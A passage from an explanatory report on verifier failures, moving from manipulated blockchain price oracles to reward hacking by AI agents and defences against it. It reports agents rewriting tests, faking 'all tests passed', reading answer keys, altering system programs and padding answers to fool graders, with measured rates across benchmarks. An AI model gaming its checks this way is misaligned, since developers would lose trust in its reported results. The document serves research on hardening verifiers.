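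Both contracts accepted a price that no legitimate source had issued, but they required very different repairs. Supra could correct its code, while Ostium had no faulty contract to correct and had to secure the machines that could produce a valid signature. The false price at Ostium was for bitcoin, one of the most heavily traded assets in the world. Heavy trading makes a market price expensive to move, but the attacker did not need to trade bitcoin to falsify its price.

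An independent second check would have helped in both cases. QuillAudits recommends that lenders compare sources before trusting a price, so that a fault in one oracle's signature check cannot expose a whole pool of loans. In a theft from a service called KelpDAO, a forged message between two blockchains passed because it needed only one verifier's approval. OpenZeppelin, another security company, says the attack would have failed if two independent verifiers had been required to agree. Both companies sell security work and so have an interest in recommending more of it, but their reasoning can be judged separately from that interest.

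### True reports of a price that somebody moved

A lender on a blockchain typically sets a borrower's limit by a formula such as

limit = c × q × p,

where q is the number of tokens deposited, p is the price the oracle reports, and c is a safety factor below one. With c at 0.5, collateral worth $100 supports a loan of $50. If the price doubles, so does the limit, regardless of why it doubled. When the price falls back, the borrower can walk away and leave the lender with tokens that are worth less than the loan.

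The best-known case is Mango Markets, a lending and trading service that lost over $110 million in October 2022. Avraham Eisenberg, a trader, bought enough of the service's token, MNGO, to raise its price many times over, then borrowed other people's deposits against the gain. The oracles reported the prices at which MNGO was trading. Eisenberg said publicly that he had used the service as designed and broken no law.

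In April 2024 a federal jury in New York convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three verdicts. He set aside the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district, which has no bearing on whether manipulation took place. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because he found too little evidence that Eisenberg had made a false representation to Mango. That finding fits the technical facts, since every message was authentic and every reported price had actually occurred.

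As with the badly worded questions discussed earlier, the oracle gave a correct answer to the wrong question. The lender's code requested the token's trading price, but the lender needed to know how much money it could recover by selling the collateral if the borrower disappeared. The two figures are close in a busy market but can be very far apart in a thin one.

A simple trading pool shows why. Such a pool is a contract that holds x tokens and y dollars, quotes a price of y/x, and requires every trade to leave the product xy unchanged (ignoring fees). For the price to rise by a factor m, the dollars in the pool must grow by a factor √m and the tokens must shrink by the same factor. Buyers therefore have to put in

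y(√m − 1) dollars.

The cost of doubling the price rises in proportion to the depth of the pool, from about $41,000 if the pool holds $100,000 to about $4.1 million if it holds $10 million. In a busy market, people who own the token elsewhere sell at the inflated price, which pushes it down again. This correction comes late if hardly anyone trades the token. The formula overstates what a manipulator eventually loses, because the manipulator still owns the tokens, so a lender that wants to be safe has to keep its loans well below the cost it gives.

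Moonwell, a lender on a blockchain called Base, accepted a thinly traded token named MAMO as collateral. MAMO's whole supply was worth about $6 million, and about $1.18 million of it traded in a day, according to The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base*. On 27 August 2026 an attacker drove the price up, borrowed against the token and took about $8.7 million. MAMO traded at both $0.0101 and $0.4739 within 24 hours.

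The inflated price was only part of the cause. Anmol (2026), in *Moonwell $8.7M mMAMO Exchange Rate Inflation Exploit (Explained)*, found that an accounting gap in Moonwell's limit on MAMO collateral let the attacker's collateral count for about 3.7 times the tokens formally deposited. By Anmol's figures, the attacker had deposited about 15.1 million MAMO, and the highest price Moonwell accepted was about $0.40, 38 times the starting price. With a safety factor of 0.5, the inflated price alone would have supported loans of about $3 million. The accounting gap raised that to about $11 million, roughly what the attacker borrowed. A perfect price feed would have prevented the theft, because even the overcounted collateral was worth very little at the original price, and a sound accounting rule would also have prevented most of it.

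According to Anmol, the attacker spent about $7.5 million buying MAMO, more than the market value of the entire supply beforehand. The purchases were worthwhile because Moonwell would lend so much against MAMO at the inflated price. About two hours after the borrowing started, Moonwell cut its borrowing limits on Base to almost zero, which halted new loans in every market there, including those unrelated to MAMO. By then, other traders had begun liquidating the attacker's position, repaying parts of the debt in exchange for collateral, but most of the borrowed money was already on its way to another chain.

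Nostra, a lender on the Starknet blockchain, disclosed a loss of about $3.5 million on 17 September 2026. The collateral was Nostra's own token, NSTR, worth about $421 by one researcher's estimate. According to Rekt's *Nostra* (2026), a new pool that held very little money had begun to influence the price data that Nostra's oracle provider, Pragma, received. The oracle combined the pool's quote with a sound one, and the resulting price was about 8,306 times too high. All the NSTR in circulation was worth an estimated $550,000 that morning, so the loan was more than six times that total. A rule that compared the two amounts would have blocked the loan even if the true price was unknown.

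Nostra had some warning. In March 2025 it had paused borrowing against two other tokens after its oracle overstated their value about threefold, and it admitted then that it had no fallback source. Pragma says it had told Nostra that the NSTR feed was high-risk, although Pragma has a reputation to protect. As of 23 September, Nostra's lending was still suspended and Nostra had not published the promised post-mortem.

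### What protects a price feed

Time-averaged prices are a common defence. Instead of the latest price, the lender uses the average over a window, such as the past 30 minutes. If the price is m times its normal level for a fraction f of the window, the average rises by a factor of

1 + f(m − 1).

Averaging the price over time works best against a flash loan, a loan that exists only on blockchains. The borrower needs no collateral, because the code cancels the whole transaction unless the money is repaid before it ends. Someone with no capital can therefore briefly control a very large sum. But if the price returns to normal by the end of the same transaction, it has been wrong for no time, so f is zero and the average does not change.

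Averaging is weaker against a manipulator who can hold the price for longer. A price 40 times too high for one minute out of 30 still makes the average 2.3 times too high. Averaging the logarithm of the price instead reduces that factor to 40^(1/30), an error of about 13%, but this version reacts more strongly to a brief collapse. Any average also lags behind real changes. If a token loses half its value and stays there, a 30-minute average is still at 83% of the old price ten minutes later. During that time the lender overvalues the collateral by at least two-thirds, and borrowers can take out loans against it. Lengthening the window reduces the effect of a brief spike but prolongs the overvaluation after a crash.

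The record of flash-loan thefts is consistent with some improvement in price feeds. Tim Hall and Remo Stieger studied 72 such attacks between February 2020 and July 2024, with losses of $1.211 billion. They divided the attacks into those that manipulated a price feed and those that exploited a flaw in a service's own logic. Price-feed manipulation accounted for 72% of the losses up to January 2022 and 45% afterwards. *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* (Chowdhary, 2026) summarises their paper in the Journal of Financial Crime.

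These are shares of money lost, and a few large thefts dominate them. A single attack that cost $181 million makes up about 15% of the total for all four and a half years. Losses from price manipulation could also have risen while their share fell. The study cannot show that lenders have since solved the problem, because its data end two years before the incidents of 2026 and some of those incidents would not have qualified. Rekt notes that nobody used a flash loan at Nostra, and QuillAudits says the same of Ostium. Moonwell's loss involved both an inflated price and an accounting gap, so it would have been hard to put in either category.

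Using several sources protects against a fault in any one of them, provided the oracle combines them sensibly. The usual method is to take the median, the middle value when the quotes are ranked. With three sources, one absurd quote doesn't affect the median if the other two agree. With two, the median is the same as the mean, so an absurd quote pulls the result halfway towards itself. Nostra's oracle reported a price 8,306 times too high. If it took a simple mean of two quotes, the false one was about 16,600 times the correct one. An oracle with two sources can't determine which quote is wrong, but it can detect that they disagree and withhold the price.

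More sources help only if they are independent. Three websites that take their figures from the same pool amount to one source. An obscure token may have no other sources to add, and MAMO traded mainly in two pools. In such cases, some providers publish no price. In July 2026, CF Benchmarks, a company that calculates price indices, had trouble calculating its dollar rate for UMA, the token whose holders settle Polymarket's disputes. Its *CALCULATION FAILURE of CF UMA-Dollar Spot Rate* (2026) attributes the failures to thin trading and wide gaps between buyers' and sellers' offers. CF Benchmarks' *U_CMETHUSD_RTI Calculation Failure* (2026) records that the company had ended another index in February because there was too little trading to support it. Publishing no price prevents loans based on a false one, but it also leaves lenders unable to tell which existing loans have become unsafe. It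 is better to check whether a token has a reliable price before accepting it as collateral.

A lender can limit sudden changes by rejecting or trimming any new price that differs from the last one by more than a set percentage. Even a very loose limit would have stopped the false prices at Bonzo and Nostra. But a limit does not stop a patient manipulator, since a price that may rise 10% an hour can rise almost tenfold in a day. It also delays the response to a genuine crash, for the same reason that averaging does.

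Such limits can also produce a false price. Aave, a large lender, caps the rate at which it values wstETH, a token that represents ether on deposit with the Ethereum network. Two settings used to calculate the cap became inconsistent, and the cap dropped below the true rate. Aave then valued the token about 2.85% too low. This triggered the liquidation of roughly 10,938 wstETH and affected 34 accounts, according to index.vn, which relays a post-mortem by the risk-management company Chaos Labs. Moonwell made a larger error of this kind in February 2026. A new price component left out one of the two exchange rates it needed and valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12, according to The Defiant. The mistake left $1.78 million in bad debt. Contributors noticed it within four minutes, but correcting the feed required a vote and a waiting period that took five days.

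In both accidents the incoming data were authentic and accurate, and nobody had manipulated market prices. The lender's own formula introduced the error when it converted the data into a price. Every additional safeguard is another formula that somebody has to configure and maintain, so a lender gains from adding one only if it is more likely to catch a false price than to create one. Caps on total lending are less subject to this trade-off because they do not alter the price and they limit the losses from a wrong one. However, Moonwell's experience with MAMO shows that a cap has to cover every way collateral can grow.

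### Which of these faults a signature can stop

Signatures stop outsiders from forging messages as long as the contract checks the signatures correctly and only the legitimate source can produce them. Supra's contract did not check them correctly, and at Ostium the legitimate source was no longer the only one able to produce them.

Signatures offer limited protection against an altered instrument because they protect a reading only from changes made after signing. If a weather office signs its data at headquarters, anyone who can change the numbers between the station and headquarters can get a false reading signed. A chip inside the thermometer that signed each reading would prevent this, but it would still have signed 21.9°C on the evening of 15 April. Signatures do nothing about a moved price, because the price in the message is the price at which people were trading. In both cases they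 do preserve evidence, since a source cannot later deny a reading that it signed.

Rewards for AI agents can go wrong in the same three ways. An agent alters the instrument when it rewrites the tests for its own code. It forges a message when it writes "all tests passed" where the verifier looks for results, although no test has run. It moves the quantity being measured when it fills a sign-up page with offers of free gifts, so that thousands of people register who will never use the product. In this last case, the verifier counts the sign-ups correctly.

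## How agents' rewards are checked, and how the checks fail

An agent may work for ten hours and run thousands of commands before anyone scores the result. The verifier checks only part of the record of that work, and whatever it leaves out can let the agent receive a reward it did not deserve.

### What each kind of verifier observes

A test suite runs the agent's program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, so even a large suite checks only the inputs somebody thought to include. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set agents 20 programming tasks that they estimate would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. In one task, the agent has to write a new version of a program that helps code editors analyse Java, and the verifier compares the new program's answers with those of an existing program in 68,186 tests.

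Other verifiers inspect the final state of the machine, such as which files exist and which services are running. Desai and colleagues score the final state of the agent's container, a sealed-off virtual computer, and ignore the commands that led there. The agent can then choose its own method, but very different sequences of actions can end in the same state. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues describe a task in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) in which the agent had to record network traffic and report the addresses it found. One agent instead copied the addresses from the program's source code, and its report looked just like one based on a recording.

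Some qualities are hard to test mechanically, such as whether a chat application is pleasant to use. For several such tasks in *SWE-Marathon*, an AI judge uses the finished application through its screen and scores it against a rubric, a list of written criteria. The reward is the lower of the judge's score and the score from ordinary tests, so a high score from the judge cannot make up for a failed test. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) does not use AI judges for scoring, because they can favour their own outputs, overlook errors in code and respond to text inserted to sway them. It can do without them because a calculation or simulation can score the results of its 26 engineering tasks. For example, a simulator flies each aircraft that an agent designs on 34 hidden test flights.

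A verifier can also check intermediate steps. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) divides each of 69 software projects into 5 to 15 steps, each with its own verifier and a budget of two to four hours. Every step starts from the agent's earlier code, and most verifiers retest earlier features. Checking each step shows where a project went wrong, but not how the agent worked within a step. It also adds chances for error. If each verifier wrongly rejected 1% of correct steps, independently of the others, an agent that completed all 15 steps of a project correctly would still fail it 14% of the time.

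### Two definitions of an unreliable reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe an agent that moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each. Let T(s) be the true reward in state s, the one its designers intend, and O(s) the reward it actually observes. A corruption function C links the two:

O(s) = C(s, T(s)).

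The corruption function C leaves the reward unchanged when nothing is wrong. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reward of 1. In that state, C turns every true reward into 1. The definition also covers faults in the rules that assign reward. In a boat-racing game, a trained agent kept circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets while losing every race. This earned a high game score, but the true reward was zero.

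Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent cannot solve this problem using rewards alone. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. For any world with true reward T, another world with true reward 1 − T and a different corruption function produces the same observed rewards. The agent receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t. If every true reward and every corruption is possible, an agent's worst-case shortfall from the best policy is therefore at least half the largest shortfall possible. The robot cannot tell from its rewards whether the false one is for the shower or for baking cakes. To do better, it needs an assumption from outside the reward data, such as that rewards are accurate while it is in the laboratory.

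Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare ways of behaving instead of individual states. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it can expect. Two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward it stands in for, are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

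J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the measured reward and lowers the true one.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy gives 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the second result. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the proxy never ranks one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers.

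That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic one day in ten and does nothing else, while another cleans the kitchen every day. The proxy gives the first policy 0.1 and the second 0, but their true values are 0.1 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: over all random policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem and a corrected version of its counterpart, which says that useful unhackable proxies always exist over a finite set of policies, subject to a mild condition. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the first theorem is the relevant one for them.

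Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy fails if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward, even if training would never reach either of them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical standard, under which a proxy should correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy. Training then has to keep the new policy close to the starting one, since the correlation may fail elsewhere.

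A reward can meet one definition and not the other. If a verifier adds 0.1 to every score, every observed reward is corrupt in Everitt and colleagues' sense, but the reward can't be hacked because the ranking of policies stays the same.

### Gaming and tampering

Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts any list, and the verifier tests it on three lists. An agent games the check if it submits a program that stores the answers for those three lists and cannot sort any others. It tampers with the check if it submits a program that, instead of sorting, changes the recorded verdict from "fail" to "pass". In both cases the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

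A practical way to tell gaming from tampering is to run an untouched copy of the verifier on the same submission, somewhere the agent cannot reach. A program that stores the expected answers will pass again, but one that passed by altering the verdict will fail. Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction somewhat imprecise, because a reward function could in principle take account of the state of the grading equipment and penalise any change to it. Tampering would then be another behaviour that a well-written check scores badly. The distinction is still useful for choosing a defence, because protecting the verifier does not stop a program that passes without tampering but fails to do the intended task.

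*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,632 successful hacks of tasks in which agents work by typing commands. In 62% of them, the submission passed the tests but implemented no real logic. In 15% the agent read the verifier's code or an answer key, and in 12% it replaced or altered system programs. The categories overlap. Because the agents were told to look for ways around the verifier, the figures show which weaknesses were easy to exploit. They suggest that most of these weaknesses were in what the verifiers checked.

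### What a wrong acceptance teaches

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on rewards from an automatic checker, or verifier. The training strengthens whatever the verifier accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses what happens when some of the accepted answers are wrong, assuming that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. If the verifier accepts the model's answer with probability p, and a share q of accepted answers are wrong, then the model's answer is correct with probability p(1 − q).

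Training pushes p upwards, because p is the average reward. It does not directly control q. Correctness falls while reward rises whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p).

A verifier can accept more answers but fewer correct ones if the share of wrong answers among those it accepts rises enough to outweigh the higher acceptance rate. Suppose it accepts half of all answers and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If acceptance later reaches 70% but half of the accepted answers are wrong, that figure falls to 35%. The developer's chart shows the 20-point rise in acceptance but not the five-point fall in correct answers.

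Whether q grows depends on how common wrong answers are among the accepted answers and on how the answers resemble one another. Wrong answers contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. If the features that separate correct answers from rejected ones are even more pronounced in the wrong answers that pass, learning to be correct also teaches the model to hack. Other patterns of resemblance can keep hacking down. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved when 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when the share was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

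They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment made hacking unusually easy, since the shortcut was in every prompt and the model had already learned from examples that used it, so the result can't be used to estimate the size of this gap in ordinary training.

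A developer could not have found the problem in the training record, however detailed. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing a world in which every accepted answer is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both, so the prompts, answers, scores and model weights have the same probabilities, and any test based on them would flag a problem equally often. The argument resembles the one Everitt and colleagues make with mirror-image worlds. The remedy in both cases is information from outside the reward, which Moya and colleagues get by auditing some accepted answers.

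### Lenient and strict errors

Verifiers also reject good work, and developers often have to choose which error to risk. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared these errors in a setting where a computer can calculate the true reward exactly. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by naming the features that determined the decision, such as the user's role or the destination of the data. The rules covered 124,416 possible situations, and a program could go through all of them to work out which features had mattered. The true reward ran from 0 to 1 and was higher for explanations that named the relevant features and left out the others.

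Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven kinds of imperfect verifier and trained the same four-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. They also scored every attempt with the exact check in the background. The model started at 0.731, and two runs trained on the exact score reached 0.838 and 0.905.

| Verifier used in training | Its error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
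| Do the named features suffice to fix the decision? | Lenient: ignores superfluous features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Does the explanation name the needed features? | Lenient: ignores superfluous features | 0.692 |
| Is "allow" or "block" correct? | Lenient: ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | Strict on average | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | Strict on average | 0.875 and 0.840 |
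| AI judge reads the explanation | Slightly strict on average | 0.865 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained against the first lenient verifier. In one explanation from late in training, it cited eight features, although only three determined the decision. This verifier scored held-out explanations at 0.940 in the run that ended with a true score of 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision passed nearly every attempt from the start. This left no difference between good and bad attempts for the model to learn from, and it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps.

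The outdated rules did little harm because the verifier gave scores that were too low but mostly kept them in the right order, and this kind of training depends on comparisons between attempts. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. They found that

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that taught the model anything,

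where damage is the true score lost compared with exact training. The coefficient β was 1.81 for lenient verifiers and 0.77 for strict ones, which makes lenient errors about 2.3 times as harmful.

This ratio compares the damage done by equal amounts of misranking. The total damage was about the same for the verifier that misread 15% of features and the lenient one that the model exploited by padding. The verifier that misread features misranked often and affected every training step, while the lenient one gave no useful signal on many steps.

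The direction of the result was more consistent than its size. On a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. Padding lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, by between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, including the model's numerical precision, but none explained it. They used no model larger than four billion parameters.

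They also cite a contrary result from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who added random errors to the checking of school mathematics problems and found wrong rejections more harmful than wrong acceptances. Both findings can hold if the harm depends on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random wrong acceptances reward no particular habit, so the model has nothing consistent to learn from them, but a verifier that always overlooks padding rewards padding every time. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend strictness when a verifier must be either too strict or too lenient, which is sensible for systematic errors but has less support for random ones.

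### How often agents hack

Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each of their 20 tasks, for a total of 1,300 runs. An AI judge read each run's record and rated how suspicious it was. In 13.8% of runs the agent took at least one step towards a hack, such as probing the verifier, and in 10.2% (132 runs) it submitted work that contained a hack. None of those 132 runs earned any reward. Rates differed widely between models, with GPT-5.5 submitting a hack in 26% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

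Cole and colleagues ran 14 models eight times on each of 26 tasks and found attempts to cheat in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. None of the attempts to tamper with the verifier raised a score. Eight of the 38 trials earned some reward by exploiting the task itself, and Cole and colleagues set those scores to zero.

Both studies count only the hacks that their reviewers found. A hack that both the verifier and the reviewers missed would be counted as an honest success, so "none of 132" refers to identified hacks. Bercovich and colleagues measured how reliable such reviews are. Their AI judge, set to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, caught 82% of hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it could read only the commands and their results. When hacking is rare, false alarms can outnumber the hacks caught. If 13 runs in 1,000 contained a hack, the judge with access to the reasoning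 would flag about 11 of them, along with about 49 honest runs. Cole and colleagues avoided this problem by checking each counted case by hand.

The *Terminal Wrench* figure refers to tasks rather than runs. While reviewing one benchmark, Bercovich and colleagues noticed that agents could bypass more than 15% of its verifiers. They then instructed agents to pass 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks without doing the work, and in over 40,000 attempts confirmed hacks of 331 tasks, or 17.8%. The total depends on how strictly researchers confirm a hack. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) gives 323 hackable tasks and Zeng, Zhong and colleagues give 409, although both report 3,632 hacking runs. *Terminal Wrench* lists 14 of the 89 tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, as hackable, while the later audit counts 47.

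*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in its tasks. In one task, an agent has to design a protein so that a manager can assess its abilities, and a leftover log reveals where a colleague's designs are stored. Opening those designs counts as cheating, whether or not it helps. Of the nine agents tested, Grok 4.7 had the highest overall cheating score, 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, 11.2%. Each score is an average of ten equally weighted categories, so it is not the percentage of runs that involved cheating. The software category counts a task if any attempt at it involved cheating, while the sycophancy category measures how far the model's probability estimates move towards the user's opinion.

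The average also combines very different rates. GPT-6 Astra cheated in none of its drawing tasks and in all of its computation tasks. The rate also varies with the software around the model. Muse Spark 1.3 averaged 41.6% across nine categories with its maker's own agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, hid shortcuts in text-based games so that a program could detect their use without a judge. Averaged over 12 models and four kinds of shortcut, 17.2% of three-game sequences contained at least one hack. If hacks occurred independently, that would be about 6% of games. The true figure per game is probably higher, because in a related experiment models that had hacked once nearly always did so again.

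| Study | What it counts | Out of | Result | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | Runs with an attempt | 1,300 runs | 13.8% | Ordinary instructions |
| Desai and colleagues | Submitted hacks that earned reward | 132 identified hacks | 0% | Ordinary instructions |
| Cole and colleagues | Trials with an attempt | 2,912 trials | 1.3% | Ordinary instructions |
| Cole and colleagues | Attempts that earned reward | 38 attempts | 21% | Ordinary instructions |
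| Bercovich and colleagues | Tasks with a confirmed hack | 1,860 tasks | 17.8% | Agents told to hack |
| Phan and colleagues | Average of ten category scores | No single total | 11.2% to 77.9% | Planted opportunities |
| Roth and colleagues | Game sequences with a hack | Sequences of three games | 17.2% | Planted opportunities |

The same events can produce a low rate per trial and a high rate per task. Each *OWE-Bench* task had 112 trials. If the 38 attempts were spread at random, they would affect 1.3% of trials but about 77% of tasks (1 − (1 − 0.013)¹¹²), or roughly 20 of the 26. More trials per task would raise the second figure even if agents behaved no worse. A rate per trial mainly measures how agents behave, while the share of tasks that agents can break when told to hack depends on the verifiers and on how hard somebody searched for weaknesses.

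The share of hacking attempts that earned reward was 21% in *OWE-Bench* and zero among the submitted hacks in *SWE-Marathon*. This difference does not show that the *OWE-Bench* verifiers are worse, because *OWE-Bench* scores are continuous and an attempt can earn a small fraction of the reward, whereas a *SWE-Marathon* submission must pass outright. The attempts also came from different models on different tasks. To know how much training reward is false, a developer needs a different figure, the share of rewarded runs that contain a hack.

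### Clean copies of the checking code

Tampering becomes much harder if the verifier runs on a separate machine with its own copy of the checking code and receives only the agent's finished work. Cole and colleagues transfer only the files that a task names in advance. Zeng, Liu and Lin also rebuild each program from its source code, so that nothing the agent compiled affects the result. They then run the program from an account that cannot change the score.

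Zeng, Zhong and colleagues measured the effect on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, using Claude Opus 5 as the attacker. The separation cut the success rate of attacks based on publicly documented hacks from 95.4% to 18.3%. When the attacker could read the verifier's code, its success rate fell only from 99.3% to 96.1%. An attacker with that access can produce work that satisfies only the verifier's checks, and a clean copy of the verifier will accept that work too.

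Separation interferes little with legitimate solutions if the list of transferred files is right. Without instructions to hack, Opus 5 passed the tasks 93.1% of the time before separation and 94.4% after. If the list is too short, valid solutions may be rejected because they depend on a file that nobody expected, and a list that is too long lets altered files through.

### Hidden checks

An agent cannot store the answers to tests it has never seen. In most *SWE-Marathon* tasks, the agent can run some checks as it works, but the verifier applies stricter hidden ones at the end. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole and colleagues scored finished work on both the cases agents had received and hidden cases. Scores on the hidden cases were 18 points lower on average. One software submission in seven passed every check available to the agent but scored zero on the hidden ones.

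Most of that gap is probably not hacking. Some hidden cases are meant to differ from the examples, and without the two most extreme tasks the gap is 12 points. An engineer who tests a design too narrowly can produce the same result without cheating. But in training, a verifier that used only the visible cases would reward work that fails on other cases, whether or not the agent was hacking.

When every check is hidden, an agent gets no feedback. Desai and colleagues point out that it then needs over-specific instructions, because it cannot test its reading of them as an engineer would. If the instructions are incomplete, hidden tests produce the unfair rejections described earlier for SWE-bench. Zeng, Liu and Lin try to avoid this by deriving the instructions and the tests from the same published standard or existing program, and by having experienced engineers review every task twice. Such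 care takes a lot of work. Cole and colleagues, for example, accepted only 26 of roughly 400 tasks that had passed their automatic checks.

### Querying the running system

Some hacks change how a result looks without changing how the program behaves, and a verifier can catch them by watching the program run. One *Multi-step SWE* project requires the agent to modernise a web application until it no longer triggers warnings about obsolete functions. During testing, an attack passed an early version of the verifier by turning the warnings off. The revised verifier collects the warnings inside the running application.

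A project on faster encryption had a similar weakness. A submission that stored its earlier results appeared to run 194 times faster than the original, while the reference solution was only 38 times faster. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call, so stored results no longer help. Varying the inputs this way often takes little effort, and it tests what the developer cares about more directly than a fixed benchmark does.

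The drawback is that the verifier has to run code written by the agent it is grading. Zeng, Liu and Lin treat all such code as potentially hostile and stop the agent's processes before calculating the reward. An AI judge that operates an application also adds expense and makes errors of its own. In *SWE-Marathon*, a wrongly low mark from the judge lowers the reward even when every test passes.

### Repeated hardening

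Maintainers often repair verifiers after users report faults. Terminal Bench's maintainers, for instance, changed 28 of its 89 tasks for the current version after community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). In October 2026 Zeng, Zhong and colleagues published a way to automate the process. One AI model attacks a verifier, with full access to its code. Another model studies each successful attack and proposes a repair, and the attacker then attacks the repaired version. The cycle runs up to 15 times.

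A repair can easily block honest solutions along with the attack, so each repair has to pass three tests. First, a reviewer confirms that it has not removed a real requirement or changed the task. Second, known honest solutions must still pass. Third, a model that has seen neither the verifier nor a solution must be able to complete the task from the original instructions. After one repair, all 11 known solutions still passed, but the repair had left out a file that a new solution needed, and only the third test revealed the fault.

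The models that did the hardening were weaker than the ones that later attacked the results. The success rates per attempt against Opus 5 on the 102 Terminal Bench tasks were as follows.

| Version of the verifier | Legitimate attempts that pass | Attacks without help | Attacks using known hacks | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
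| Separate clean copy | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| After 15 rounds, repairs not tested | 71.2% | 7.5% | 4.9% | 57.5% |

Untested repairs stopped slightly more attacks but lowered the legitimate success rate by 20 percentage points. In training, a verifier repaired this way would reject more than a quarter of honest attempts, most of which the original would have accepted. Making repairs repeatedly also helped. When the repairing model instead received up to 15 attacks at once and made a single tested repair, attackers with access to the code still succeeded 83.3% of the time.

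The pass rate of legitimate attempts fell more on 155 automatically generated tasks from a collection called SETA, from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues counted every rewarded attempt as legitimate if the agent had not been told to hack, so some of the lost passes may have been shortcuts that the repaired verifier was right to reject.

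The method also needs tasks that the hardening model can already solve, because otherwise it could not test whether a repaired task was still possible. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues excluded tasks the model could not solve, so their results provide little evidence about the hardest long tasks, for which a developer may have only one reference solution and no second model able to find another.

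## Several attesters instead of one: sensors, data feeds and panels of AI judges

A payer that relies on a single verifier, even a well-hardened one, has no protection when it fails. The payer can combine several reports of the same fact so that a fault in one does not decide the payment. Engineers have long done this with sensors, and developers now do it with panels of AI judges. How much this helps depends largely on whether the attesters tend to be wrong at the same time.

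### Three thermometers

Suppose three thermometers in one room read 18.1°C, 18.4°C and 31.0°C, and the true temperature is 18.2°C. The mean is 22.5°C, more than four degrees too high. The median is 18.4°C, and it would still be 18.4°C if the third thermometer read 3,000°C. In general, if at most f of n readings are faulty and n is at least 2f + 1, the median lies within the range of the correct readings, because there are too few faulty readings to push the middle value past all the correct ones.

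A median does not show how precise it is. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) treats each reading as an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of the n sensors are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f intervals. The method finds the lowest and highest points that lie in that many intervals and reports the range between them.

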